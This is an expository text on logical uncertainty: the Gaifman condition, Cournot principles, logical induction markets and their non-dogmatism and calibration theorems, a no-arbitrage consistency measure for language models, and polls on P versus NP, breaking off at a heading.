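The Gaifman condition allows a reasoner a wide range of opinions about swans and coin tosses, but only one set of opinions about arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues prove that if a probability obeys the two basic rules and the Gaifman condition, every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0. The proof starts with the simplest sentences and proceeds to more complex ones.

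1. *Finite checks.* The axioms prove "10 is the sum of two primes" and refute "11 is the sum of two primes". In general they settle every sentence of this kind, so the basic rules give it probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.
2. *True existence claims.* If "there is an n with F(n)" is true, some particular number k has the property. The axioms prove F(k), and therefore the existence claim, which gets probability 1.
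3. *False existence claims.* If no number has the property, the axioms refute F(0), F(1) and every other instance separately. Each finite statement "F(0) or … or F(n)" therefore has probability 0. The axioms may still be unable to refute the existence claim itself, and in that case the basic rules permit it any probability at all. The Gaifman condition sets it to the limit of 0, 0, 0, …, which is 0.
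4. *"For all n" sentences.* Each of these is the negation of an existence claim, so its probability is 1 minus a number that is already 0 or 1.
5. *More complicated sentences.* Take "there is an n such that, for all m, R(n, m)". By step 4, each instance has probability 1 if true and 0 if false. If some instance is true, the whole sentence follows from it and gets 1. If none is, every finite "or" of instances has probability 0, and the condition again gives the whole sentence 0. Negation then covers the sentences of the form "for all n there is an m", and the same two moves handle each further layer.

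Step 3 introduces certainty without any proof to support it. The printed proof omits this step and cites the fact used in step 2 for all existence claims, although that fact covers only the true ones. The gap is easy to fill, as shown above. The theorem also misstates the second basic rule, giving the product P(A) × P(B) instead of the sum. The rest of the proof uses the sum, and the only function that obeys the printed rule gives every sentence probability 1, including contradictions.

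If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the axioms prove that 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5, and so on for every larger even number. Each finite run of instances has probability 1 from the outset, so the Gaifman condition gives the conjecture probability 1 as well. If the conjecture is false, the axioms prove that some even number is an exception, and the conjecture has probability 0. A reasoner who satisfies the condition can therefore never be 95% confident of the conjecture. Checking more even numbers can't change the reasoner's confidence, because the reasoner was already certain how every check would come out.

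This reasoner satisfies the literal reading of Cromwell's rule because it is never wrong, but on the stricter reading it is dogmatic whenever a true sentence has no proof. The stricter reading seems better here because a list of correct answers isn't a model of how anyone should weigh evidence, and the Gaifman condition doesn't specify how to obtain the list.

### Why no formula can define these probabilities

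Nobody can obtain this certainty about arithmetic by computation. Gödel showed how to give each sentence of arithmetic a code number, so that formulas about numbers can describe sentences. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the codes of the true sentences. Suppose there were such a formula, T. Gödel's technique produces a sentence L that the axioms prove equivalent to "T does not hold of the code of L". T would then hold of L's code exactly when L is false, which contradicts the assumption that T holds only of the codes of true sentences and of all of them.

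Suppose a formula of arithmetic defined a probability satisfying the Gaifman condition by giving a series of approximations that converges to each sentence's probability. Another formula of arithmetic could then express that the approximations for a given sentence converge to 1. By the collapse theorem, that formula would pick out exactly the true sentences, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Arithmetic can define everything a program can compute, as well as the limit of a program's successive guesses, so no program can compute or even converge to such a probability.

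Adding vocabulary for physical observations doesn't help, because the enlarged language still contains all of arithmetic. Gaifman and Snir, who stipulated that every arithmetical truth has probability 1, knew of the problem. They proposed counting a prior as definable if a formula defines its values on simple empirical sentences such as "the 50th toss landed heads", since those values fix all the others. This makes sense if the purpose is to study empirical credences and the mathematics only helps state them. But Mercier and colleagues object that the formula then covers none of the mathematically complex hypotheses that arithmetic was included to express. Restricting the prior to arithmetical sentences below some fixed complexity would make it definable on those sentences, but computable only on the ones that a finite check can settle.

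### Positive probability for every possibility

Cromwell's rule also suggests that any sentence that could be true should have a positive probability. Hutter and colleagues trace this idea to the 19th-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, who held that an event of probability zero, singled out in advance, will not happen. His principle implies that anything that might happen has a positive probability. Their strong Cournot principle requires a positive probability for every satisfiable sentence, one that is true under at least one interpretation of the language.

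This principle conflicts with the Gaifman condition, for example over the consistency of the axioms. A proof is a finite string of symbols, so it too has a code number. Consistency can therefore be expressed by the sentence Con: "for all n, n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms".

- Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that the axioms, if consistent, don't prove Con. There is therefore an interpretation in which all the axioms are true and Con is false. The strong Cournot principle, applied to a reasoner who accepts the axioms, requires P(not Con) to be above 0.
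- If the axioms are consistent, no number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1. For each number, a finite check establishes this, so every instance of Con has probability 1. The Gaifman condition then requires P(Con) = 1 and P(not Con) = 0.

The interpretation in which Con fails contains extra objects, called non-standard numbers, that come after all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on and obey the same axioms. One of them counts as the code of a proof of a contradiction, but it corresponds to no proof that anyone could write down. Hutter and colleagues give a simpler example, using axioms without addition or multiplication. They add a second chain of numbers to the ordinary ones and consider a property that holds of everything except one member of the added chain. A reasoner who is certain of this interpretation gives probability 1 to every instance that the language can name and probability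 0 to the claim that everything has the property.

Neither the Gaifman condition nor the strong Cournot principle represents ordinary doubt about whether the axioms are consistent. People with this doubt fear that a real contradiction exists and that nobody has found it yet. The Gaifman condition is closer to their question because it concerns ordinary proofs, but it still doesn't represent their doubt. The strong Cournot principle assigns its positive probability to a proof with a non-standard code, which isn't what they fear. If a real contradiction did exist, the axioms would prove everything, and no probability could obey the two basic rules.

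Hutter and colleagues keep the Gaifman condition and weaken the other requirement. Their plain Cournot principle requires nonzero probability only for sentences that are true in some *separating* interpretation. Roughly, an interpretation is separating if, whenever a general claim has an exception, the language has a name for at least one such exception. The interpretation with the added chain isn't separating, because the only exception has no name.

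The two requirements are compatible. To prove this, list all the sentences that have a separating interpretation, and choose one such interpretation for each. Give the i-th interpretation a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), so that the weights add up to 1. Let the probability of a sentence be the total weight of the chosen interpretations in which it is true. Each sentence on the list then has a probability at least as large as the weight of the interpretation chosen for it, so the plain Cournot principle holds. The Gaifman condition holds because no weight goes to an interpretation with only nameless exceptions. Hutter and colleagues show that the two properties together are necessary and sufficient for a reasoner to be able to learn every general law that has a separating interpretation.

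The prior gives "all ravens are black" and every other law of its kind a positive probability, which is a real achievement for empirical laws. It helps much less with open questions in mathematics, because once the reasoner accepts the axioms of arithmetic, the collapse theorem applies and whichever of Goldbach's conjecture and its negation is false gets probability 0. The weaker principle allows this because a false sentence of arithmetic has no separating interpretation in which the axioms hold. The prior also can't be used in practice, because no program can produce the list of sentences that its construction starts from. Garrabrant and colleagues, citing work by Will Sawin and Abram Demski, add that the prior has no computable approximation.

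### Certainty about a false sentence

One could require only part of the condition. A program might give every sentence a probability at stage 1, revise them all at stage 2, and continue forever, with each probability approaching a limit. That limit would have to be 1 for every true "for all n" sentence, but not for more complicated true sentences. The program would resemble a mathematician who grows more confident of Goldbach's conjecture as the verified cases accumulate, but never has to be certain at any particular time.

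Sawin and Demski proved in July 2013 that even this program, if it also has some plausible coherence properties, gives "arbitrarily low limiting probabilities" to some short true sentences of the form "for all n there is an m". *New report* (2014), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released their write-up, gives the result.

A sentence about the program itself makes the difficulty visible. Gödel's technique allows one to construct a sentence D that is equivalent to this claim:

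*For every fraction e above 0 and every stage t, there is a stage after t at which the program gives D a probability below e.*

A single number can code both e and t, so D has the form "for all n there is an m". Since the program's probability for D converges, D is equivalent to the claim that the limit is 0.

1. Suppose D is false. Then there are a particular e and t such that, at every stage after t, the program gives D a probability of at least e.
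2. That statement about e and t is a true "for all n" sentence, so its own limiting probability is 1.
3. It implies that D is false, so "not D" also has a limiting probability of 1, and D has a limiting probability of 0.
4. But a probability that stays at or above e can't have 0 as its limit. So D is not false.
5. Since D is true, its limiting probability is 0.

The program becomes certain that a true sentence is false. The only coherence the argument requires is that certainty carries over from a sentence to what it implies and that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. More computing time can't correct this error, because it is in the limit itself.

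The argument shows that any program sure to become certain of every true generalization about numbers is also sure to be dogmatic about some more complicated sentence. D is a contrived example, and the argument does not imply that such a program would be dogmatic about the twin prime conjecture or any other conjecture that mathematicians care about. The collapsed probabilities of the full Gaifman condition do not have this flaw, but no program could approach them.

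Garrabrant and colleagues report that a computable process with even weakly coherent beliefs can't come to believe every true generalization with certainty unless it is dogmatic, and that if its beliefs become fully consistent in the limit, it can't do so at all. They preferred to avoid dogmatism, so their logical inductors don't satisfy the Gaifman condition.

### What remains without the condition

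Mercier and colleagues also give up the condition, but they keep the two basic rules in full, so that everything the axioms prove has probability 1. They obtain a prior of this kind by adapting a standard construction in logic:

1. Put all the sentences in a list, and begin by accepting everything that the axioms prove.
2. Take the next sentence on the list. Accept it unless it contradicts what has already been accepted, in which case accept its negation.
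3. After going through the whole list, give probability 1 to every accepted sentence and 0 to every other.

No program can carry out step 2 directly, because a program can't always tell that a contradiction will never turn up. But a program can accept a sentence provisionally, keep searching for a contradiction, and reverse its verdict if it finds one. It changes its verdict on each sentence only finitely many times, so the verdicts have a limit. The probabilities are therefore computable in the limit, which is impossible under the Gaifman condition.

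A prior built this way is as extreme as the one it replaces. It gives every sentence probability 0 or 1, so the reasoner can't learn, and it may also be wrong. The axioms can't refute "the axioms are inconsistent", so the procedure accepts that sentence if it comes early enough in the list. The reasoner is then certain that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1, but also certain of each particular number that it doesn't. The Gaifman condition is meant to rule out this combination.

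Mercier and colleagues fix the last defect by averaging priors. If one prior starts from the axioms plus "the first toss lands heads" and another from the axioms plus "the first toss lands tails", giving each a weight of 1/2 produces a prior that assigns heads a probability of 1/2 and responds to evidence. The same method works for any sentence that the axioms leave unsettled. One prior starts from the axioms plus the sentence, the other starts from the axioms plus its negation, and the weights can be chosen to give the sentence any credence between 0 and 1.

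Even so, such a reasoner can have little doubt about mathematics. If the axioms prove Goldbach's conjecture, it has probability 1, even if nobody ever finds the proof, and if they refute it, it has probability 0. A credence of 0.5 is possible only if the conjecture is independent of the axioms. But if it is independent, it must be true, because a false conjecture would have a counterexample and the axioms would refute it. Anyone who learned that the reasoner was undecided could therefore conclude that the conjecture was true, assuming the axioms are consistent. This indecision has little in common with a mathematician's logical uncertainty. Mercier and colleagues suggest that a better theory might not require a reasoner to know every theorem already, but only to be able to conclude B after learning A and learning that A implies B.

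They also prove that, as long as the demand stays, the probabilities can be at best computable in the limit. Suppose a program could at least produce lower bounds that rise towards each probability. It could then go through the list of sentences and, at each step, search for a choice between the sentence and its negation that keeps the probability of everything chosen so far above zero. One of the two always does, and a lower bound above zero would eventually confirm it. The program would then produce a complete and consistent set of sentences containing all the theorems, which is impossible by Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The same argument rules out upper bounds that fall towards each probability, because 1 minus an upper bound for a sentence is a lower bound for its negation.

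A program for one of these priors therefore gives a series of estimates without error bounds. Statisticians also rely on results that hold only in the limit, but they usually know something about how quickly the error shrinks as the sample grows, and here there is no such rate. After a trillion steps, the estimate for a sentence might be 0.97 when the limit is 0.02. The user cannot tell from the estimate, or from how long it has stayed there, whether it is close to the limit, or even whether it is too high or too low.

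## Logical induction and what it guarantees

Mathematicians have to hold opinions about conjectures long before anyone settles them, so probabilities that make sense only after endless computation are of limited use. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard for a reasoner's opinions in the meantime: no gambler with limited computing power should be able to make unlimited money at limited risk by betting at the odds they imply.

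The logical induction criterion adapts an old argument for the laws of probability. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that credences should obey these laws because credences that break them expose their holder to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses the holder money however things turn out. Avoiding every Dutch book is too much to demand in mathematics. A bookmaker who knows one theorem that the reasoner doesn't know can construct a Dutch book, so only a reasoner who knows every theorem is safe. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presented the criterion again as an answer to this difficulty.

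### Sentences as shares

Logical induction can be pictured as a market that opens on day 1 and never closes. Each sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's credence in a sentence is the price of its share, and the reasoner has to buy or sell at that price. A program computes each day's prices.

A second program, the deductive process, gradually settles the shares. Every day it publishes a finite list of sentences, and it never withdraws one. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

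A trader is a program that issues an order each day, such as "buy three shares of A and sell two of B". It must be efficient, meaning that it writes its order for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The order may depend on all prices so far, including today's, but it must vary continuously with them.

Plausible worlds let us measure how well a trader is doing before the shares are settled. An assignment of true or false to every sentence is a *plausible world* on day n if it agrees with everything published so far and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. Each plausible world gives the trader's cash and shares a definite value. A trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days and all worlds plausible at the time, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

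Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process publishes the sentence on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50. From then on, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without end.

A trader can also profit from sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. If the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B separately, ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10 once a proof of "A or B" appears. MacFie avoided undecidable sentences because bets on them may never pay out, but Garrabrant and colleagues can include them because their definition doesn't require a payout.

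### How the algorithm sets its prices

Traders react to the prices a market posts, and their reactions may make those prices wrong. Take the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy; otherwise it is false and they should sell. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, it would trade at every price. A trader whose orders change continuously with the price must pass through a price at which it neither buys nor sells. Logical inductors give a series of such sentences, one for each day, prices that approach 50 cents so closely that no efficient trader can exploit the difference.

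The algorithm first solves the problem for a single trader. Suppose a trader buys 0.7 − p shares at price p, selling if the number is negative. The algorithm adds the size of the order to the price and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. The adjusted price is 0.7, where the trader neither buys nor sells. A trader that buys 1.2 − p shares pushes the price up to 1. It still buys 0.2 of a share at that price, but it can't profit because a share is worth at most $1.

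With many sentences, the same rule adjusts all the prices at once. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, any share that the trader still buys costs $1, and any share that it still sells costs nothing, so it can't gain in any world. The algorithm finds a close enough approximation by trying one set of prices after another. On day n it accepts prices at which the trader could gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, which limits the total gain over all days to $1. (Statisticians had used a similar trick, called defensive forecasting.)

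There are infinitely many efficient traders, and the algorithm combines them into one:

1. It lists every pair of a program and a time limit, and stops any program that exceeds its limit. Every efficient trader appears somewhere in the list. The k-th trader joins the market on day k.
2. It makes a copy of each trader for every budget of b = 1, 2, 3, … dollars. A copy trades as the original does unless its losses could exceed b in some plausible world, in which case the algorithm shrinks or cancels its orders.
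3. It multiplies the orders of the k-th trader's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b) and adds all the orders together. The combined trader can lose at most the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is $2.
4. It sets each day's prices against the combined trader, whose total gain therefore never exceeds $1.

If some efficient trader exploited these prices, one of its copies would have enough money to exploit them too. The combined trader would hold a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains and could lose at most $2 on all the others, so its own gains would be unlimited too. Step 4 rules that out, so the prices form a logical inductor.

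Any algorithm that meets the criterion has many other properties. The price of every sentence converges, because a price that kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 cents would let a trader buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence the axioms refute.

The market also learns logical relationships before it reaches the limit. Lindley's scientist gave probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 to two claims, then found that they could not both be true. At those prices, a trader could sell one share in each claim for a total of $1.30, though the pair would be worth at most $1. Such sales push the sum of the prices down towards 1, although the criterion doesn't determine how much each price should fall.

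### The non-dogmatism theorems

Logical inductors need not obey Cromwell's rule every day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor, so one could set every price to 0 on day 23 without violating the criterion. Their own algorithm gives a price of exactly 0 to all but finitely many sentences on any given day, mostly because no active trader has mentioned them yet. These zeros are placeholders that the algorithm can revise later.

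The theorems concern the limiting price of a sentence A, written P∞(A), and assume that the axioms are consistent. The basic one has two halves:

- If the axioms do not prove A, then P∞(A) < 1.
- If the axioms do not refute A, then P∞(A) > 0.

To prove the second half, suppose that the axioms never refute A but its price tends to 0. A trader with $1 buys one share when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. (In the actual proof, it buys fractions of a share to keep its orders continuous.) However many shares it buys, it spends less than $1 in total. Once it holds 20 shares, its net gain is more than $19 in any world where A is true. Such a world is plausible on every day, because the axioms never refute A. The trader's possible gains are therefore unlimited and its possible loss is at most $1, so it exploits the market. The proof of the first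 half uses a trader that sells A as its price approaches 1.

If the axioms do refute A, the same strategy fails. The deductive process eventually rules out every world in which A is true, and the trader loses its dollar after buying finitely many shares.

When A is independent of the axioms, the deductive process never publishes A, so the trader never collects its winnings. Someone who thinks only settled bets matter may therefore find the proof unconvincing. But a reasoner that sells unlimited shares of a claim it can never rule out for almost nothing seems to be making a mistake, even if nobody can force it to pay.

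A separate theorem covers infinite collections of sentences. If a program can list sentences A1, A2, A3, … that are jointly consistent with the axioms, there is some ε > 0 such that:

P∞(An) ≥ ε for every n

Suppose the language includes names for an endless series of coin tosses about which the axioms imply nothing, and let Aₙ be "the first n tosses all land heads". Laplace's rule gives Aₙ a probability of 1/(n + 1), which tends to 0. A logical inductor's limiting probabilities for Aₙ stay above some fixed ε > 0, so they behave like the repaired prior that reserves weight for the law that every toss lands heads. By the same theorem, a logical inductor assigns a positive limiting probability to all the axioms of set theory holding together, if they are consistent, even though there are infinitely many of them.

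Garrabrant and colleagues also bound how close a limiting price can come to 0 or 1. Let κ(A) be the complexity of A, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. There is a constant C > 0, the same for every sentence, such that:

- If the axioms do not refute A, then P∞(A) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(A)).
- If the axioms do not prove A, then P∞(A) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(A)).

The bounds therefore keep credences further from 0 and 1 for simple sentences than for complicated ones, and they weaken quickly as descriptions get longer. A sentence that takes 333 bits to describe, about 42 characters of ordinary text, has a guaranteed minimum credence of about C × 10^(−100), and a credence near 10^(−100) is too extreme for realistic evidence to move. The bounds rule out absolute certainty but still allow credences that are dogmatic in practice.

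The remaining result compares logical inductors with an ideal predictor of data. The universal semimeasure M, which comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, predicts sequences of zeros and ones by considering every program that could generate them and giving more weight to shorter programs. (It is a "semi"-measure because its probabilities can add up to less than 1.) No program can compute it exactly. Represent the bits by new symbols that the axioms don't mention. Then there is a constant C > 0 such that, for every finite string s of bits:

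P∞(s) > C × M(s)

Taking logarithms shows that, over a sequence of any length, the limiting prices' total log score is worse than M's by less than a fixed amount, ln(1/C). The reverse is false, since no constant multiple of P∞ is a lower bound for M. For example, P∞ gives positive probability to the set of all complete, consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, which M cannot do. This is an impressive standard of prediction, but it applies to the limiting prices, which nobody ever has.

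### What holds on a particular day

A conjecture's price tends to 1 if the axioms prove it and to 0 if they refute it. In either case, the non-dogmatism theorems don't limit how extreme the price may be today. A logical inductor could price Goldbach's conjecture at 10^(−50) every day for a billion years and raise the price to 1 only after a proof appeared. Even for an independent sentence, the theorems don't give a date after which the price must be moderate.

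The results about prices before a proof apply to long lists of sentences rather than to a single conjecture. Suppose an efficient program writes out A1, A2, A3, … and we look at the price of An on day n. The deductive process may not settle An until much later.

If the axioms prove every sentence on the list, the price of An on day n tends to 1, and if they refute every one, it tends to 0. For example, suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms can't prove this in general. They can still prove it for each particular input n, because the proof can simply trace the program's run. The price on day n of the statement about input n therefore tends to 1, even if running the program on that input would take until day 2^n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying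 enough of them.

Most lists mix truths and falsehoods, and the paper has calibration results for these, provided the axioms prove or refute every sentence on the list. The results apply to any band of prices, such as those above 99.9%, that the market's prices fall in often enough for the band to collect infinite total weight. (The formal version counts prices near the edge of the band fractionally.) If the share of true sentences among those priced above 99.9% settles down to a limit, that limit is at least 99.9%, so in the long run at most 1 in 1,000 of these sentences is false. If the share never settles down, it is only guaranteed to come arbitrarily close to the band again and again.

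A forecaster can easily fake calibration, for instance by giving 80% to some claims it knows are true to improve the record of its other 80% predictions. A stronger result covers every efficient rule for selecting infinitely many sentences from the list, including rules that use the prices themselves. The average bias is the mean of price minus outcome over the selected sentences, counting 1 for true and 0 for false. It comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to 0.

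Correlated sentences show why the result doesn't guarantee convergence. For example, sentences could come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with each cluster tied to a different remote digit of π. Every sentence in a cluster is true if its digit is even and false if it is odd. If there is no practical way to calculate the digit in time, the right price is 50%. But when a cluster ends, it makes up about 90% of all the sentences so far, so the share of true sentences is above roughly 90% after a true cluster and below roughly 10% after a false one. A reasoner that gave the right price every time would therefore look badly calibrated on most days.

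The average bias does converge to 0 when the market gets feedback, meaning that the selection rule picks sentences far enough apart for an efficient program to work out the earlier answers before the market prices the next sentence. Andrew Critch, one of Garrabrant's coauthors, wrote in slides for a 2016 seminar that avoiding exploitation seemed to require calibration only on bets settled "sufficiently quickly".

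Sometimes the market's prices can also be accurate without prompt feedback. Suppose a fraction p of the sentences is true, and no efficient rule, even one using the market's prices, can pick out a subset with a different long-run frequency of truths. Then the price of An on day n tends to p. If remote digits of π are as unpredictable as they look, they should satisfy this condition, so the price of "this digit is a 7" would tend to 10%. A more general version of this result covers the clusters, for which the price tends to 50%.

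These conditions fit digit problems much better than they fit famous conjectures. The Riemann hypothesis doesn't belong to any obvious list of similar problems with known answers. A list could repeat a single conjecture forever, but then the calibration results add nothing to the fact that the conjecture's price eventually reaches 0 or 1. The calibration results also allow any finite number of confident errors, and mathematicians have made only finitely many conjectures.

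Logical inductors also avoid one form of stubbornness. On lists of this kind, the difference between today's price for An and the market's current expectation of its price on a specified later day tends to 0. A reasoner that kept a conjecture at 1% while expecting to raise it to 60% next week would violate this. News such as Zhang's theorem on prime gaps can still move the price, but the market's current prices shouldn't predict the direction.

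### Certainty about every case but not about the law

Logical inductors also violate the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability of a general claim to equal the limit of the probabilities of larger and larger finite sets of its cases. The slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2 is an example. The axioms prove for each particular input that the output is 0, 1 or 2, so every finite set of cases has a limiting probability of 1. They don't prove that this holds for all inputs, so non-dogmatism keeps the limiting probability of the general claim below 1.

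Checking more cases cannot reduce this doubt, because the limiting prices already give those cases probability 1, and conditioning on them changes nothing. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but the axioms don't prove it, its price will settle strictly between 0 and 1, and no theorem requires that price to be high.

The doubt is less troubling for questions about actual computations. If the axioms are consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the market's price on day n for "no proof of a contradiction has f(n) symbols or fewer" tends to 1. But the general statement that the axioms are consistent has a limiting price below 1. Garrabrant and colleagues attribute this to non-standard numbers, which the deductive process never rules out.

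Conditioning a logical inductor's prices on any sentence consistent with its axioms produces a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms. This works for both an independent sentence and its negation because neither has a limiting price of 0. Someone interested only in ordinary numbers may still find it odd to doubt a law while being certain of all its cases. Sawin and Demski's theorem shows that no computable process with even weakly coherent beliefs can avoid both this oddity and dogmatism.

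### Running time and convergence

The algorithm is computable but too slow to use in practice. It searches for each day's prices by trying all finite lists of sentences and fractions, and it checks each candidate against every assignment of true and false to the sentences being traded. Thirty sentences have about a billion assignments. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and compare the algorithm to Solomonoff's theory, which is useful as an ideal rather than as a tool. Users also can't restrict it to a single question, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

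A faster computer wouldn't remove the uncertainty about when to trust the prices. Suppose that some program could take any sentence A and any margin of error, and calculate a day after which the price of A would stay within that margin of 1 if A were provable. One could then decide whether any sentence is provable by running two searches at once:

1. Search for a proof of A. If one turns up, A is provable.
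2. For each margin, search for a day after the calculated deadline on which the price of A is still too low. If one turns up, A is not provable.

One of these searches must succeed. If A is unprovable, the non-dogmatism theorem implies that A's price converges to a limit below 1, so the price eventually misses a deadline. The searches would therefore decide whether A is provable. No program can do this for axioms strong enough to describe computation, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

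The construction limits how much money a trader can make. The combined trader gains at most $1 overall and can lose at most $2 on all the copies except the one being considered, so the k-th trader's copy with budget b can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the hundredth trader with a budget of $1, that is about 7.6 × 10^30 dollars. If each badly wrong price earns it 10 cents, the market could make nearly 10^32 such errors before this trader's pattern stopped being profitable. The limit also doesn't restrict when the errors occur.

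Mercier and colleagues complained that their own prior gives estimates without error bounds, and the same is true of a logical inductor's limiting prices. Logical inductors also have guarantees about prices before the limit, since the results about lists compare the price of An on day n with the truth, or with the best available frequency. But those results don't give a day after which they hold to a given accuracy.

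No learner has a single speed of convergence for all problems, as defenders can fairly point out. If two hypotheses make the same predictions until the millionth case, nobody can use the data to tell them apart sooner, and Bayesian learning is also slower when the true hypothesis starts with a small prior. But in the coin-tossing example with a weight w on the law, one can calculate how many successes will bring the law to 50%. No comparable calculation exists for a conjecture in a logical inductor, and knowing why the speed must vary between problems doesn't help a user decide whether to trust today's price.

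MacFie instead compares methods on problems of a fixed size, without taking an asymptotic limit. He considers a class of decidable problems and a probability distribution over the problems that come up, and ranks the methods that run within a time limit by their average score. The drawback is that someone must choose the distribution, and two people with different ideas of a typical problem may rank the same methods differently. Judging methods by their worst case avoids that choice but is uninformative, since the best policy is then to answer 1/2 to everything unless one can solve the problems exactly.

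### Later uses and approximations

Recent work mostly borrows the idea of a computationally limited trader without running the original algorithm. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, suggests using logical induction in games between programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. If it finds no proof within its time limit, the search gives no estimate of how likely the opponent is to cooperate. A logical inductor could instead assign a probability to "my opponent cooperates" and revise it as the search continued.

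Garrabrant and colleagues suggested a practical version, which would take a narrow subject and a modest collection of fast traders and use standard optimization methods to find prices that nearly satisfy them all. They left open whether this would work. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a related idea for language models, using Dutch books by limited traders both to measure a model's consistency and as something to train against.

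The measure starts from a finite set of statements with known logical relations between them. A trader may buy or sell up to one share in total, at prices set by the model's credences. The model's exploitability is the largest profit a trader can guarantee, whichever statements turn out to be true. If a model gives a claim 70% and its negation 50%, a trader can sell half a share of each for a total of 60 cents and will have to pay out exactly 50 cents, so the exploitability is at least 10 cents. The measure also counts it as an inconsistency if the model gives the same statement different credences in different wordings or languages.

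Unlike the logical induction criterion, this measure applies to a model's answers at a single time, so it doesn't need an infinite future, but it also doesn't protect against dogmatism. Suppose a model gives an open conjecture 100% and its negation 0%, in every wording, and the known logical relations don't settle the conjecture. A trader who sells a share of the conjecture for $1 breaks even if it is true and gains $1 if it is false. The guaranteed profit is therefore zero, and the model counts as perfectly consistent. A logical inductor can't stay at 100% on a sentence that the axioms leave open, because its criterion counts gains in any world that is still plausible, and a trader can keep adding to the bet.

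## How experts' confidence in mathematical conjectures has fared

Mathematicians can't run the logical induction algorithm, but they still have to decide how far to trust unproved claims to help them choose which theorems to attempt. Some have recorded their opinions with dates, and in 2026 people and AI systems settled enough famous conjectures to check a few of those opinions. Much of the record comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, because its researchers regularly poll one another.

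### Three polls on P versus NP

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. One problem in NP is satisfiability (SAT), which is to decide whether some way of setting the variables in a logical formula to true or false makes the whole formula true. Checking a setting is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to find one. If P = NP, there is a fast way to solve every problem in NP, including SAT. Whether P = NP has been an open question since the early 1970s.

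*The P=?NP Poll* (Gasarch, 2002) reports the first of three polls on whether P equals NP. *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (Gasarch, 2019) reports the third and also gives the earlier results.

| Poll | Respondents | P ≠ NP | P = NP | P ≠ NP among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 (61%) | 9 (9%) | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 (83%) | 12 (8%) | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 (88%) | 15 (12%) | 88% |

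(Gasarch (2019), in *Third Poll on P vs NP and related Questions is out now!*, puts the last figure for P ≠ NP at "about 80%", but the counts in the poll article give 88%.)

Most of the rise from 61% to 88% comes from the disappearance of undecided respondents rather than from growing confidence, since the split among those who chose a side has hardly changed. In 2002, 22 people offered no opinion. In 2019 Gasarch used an online form with yes and no buttons, and he suspects that people felt obliged to press one.

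A poll also doesn't measure how strongly people hold their beliefs. If 88% of a field is certain that a conjecture is true and 12% is certain that it is false, the poll gives the same result as if both groups only leaned slightly towards their answers. Two people also gave inconsistent answers. They voted for P = NP but said that the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes that builds on NP, does not collapse, even though P = NP would make it collapse.

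Gasarch reports that 99% of the respondents known to have thought seriously about the problem chose P ≠ NP, against 87% of the rest. These figures can't both be exact shares of the 124 respondents. For one dissenter to make up 1% of the experts, there must be at least 67 experts. That leaves at most 57 other respondents, 14 of whom dissented, so the dissenting share among them is at least about 25%, not 13%. The experts may well have been more confident, but the size of the gap is unreliable.

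Gasarch also tested whether people distinguish how likely P ≠ NP is to be true from how likely it is to be proved soon. He asked respondents what they would believe if three eminent theorists woke them at 3 a.m., announced that someone had resolved P versus NP, and ran off without saying which way. Suppose someone is 95% confident that P ≠ NP, which is odds of 19 to 1. Suppose they also think that a fast algorithm, if one exists, is 19 times as likely to be found by tomorrow as a proof of P ≠ NP would be if P ≠ NP is true. The news should then bring them to even odds. Of the 89 believers in P ≠ NP who answered, 72 stuck with it and 17 switched. Gasarch had expected more to switch and said he would have done so himself. Some respondents had a good reason not to switch, since the three theorists he named all believe P ≠ NP and work on proving things of that kind.

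### Williams's estimates

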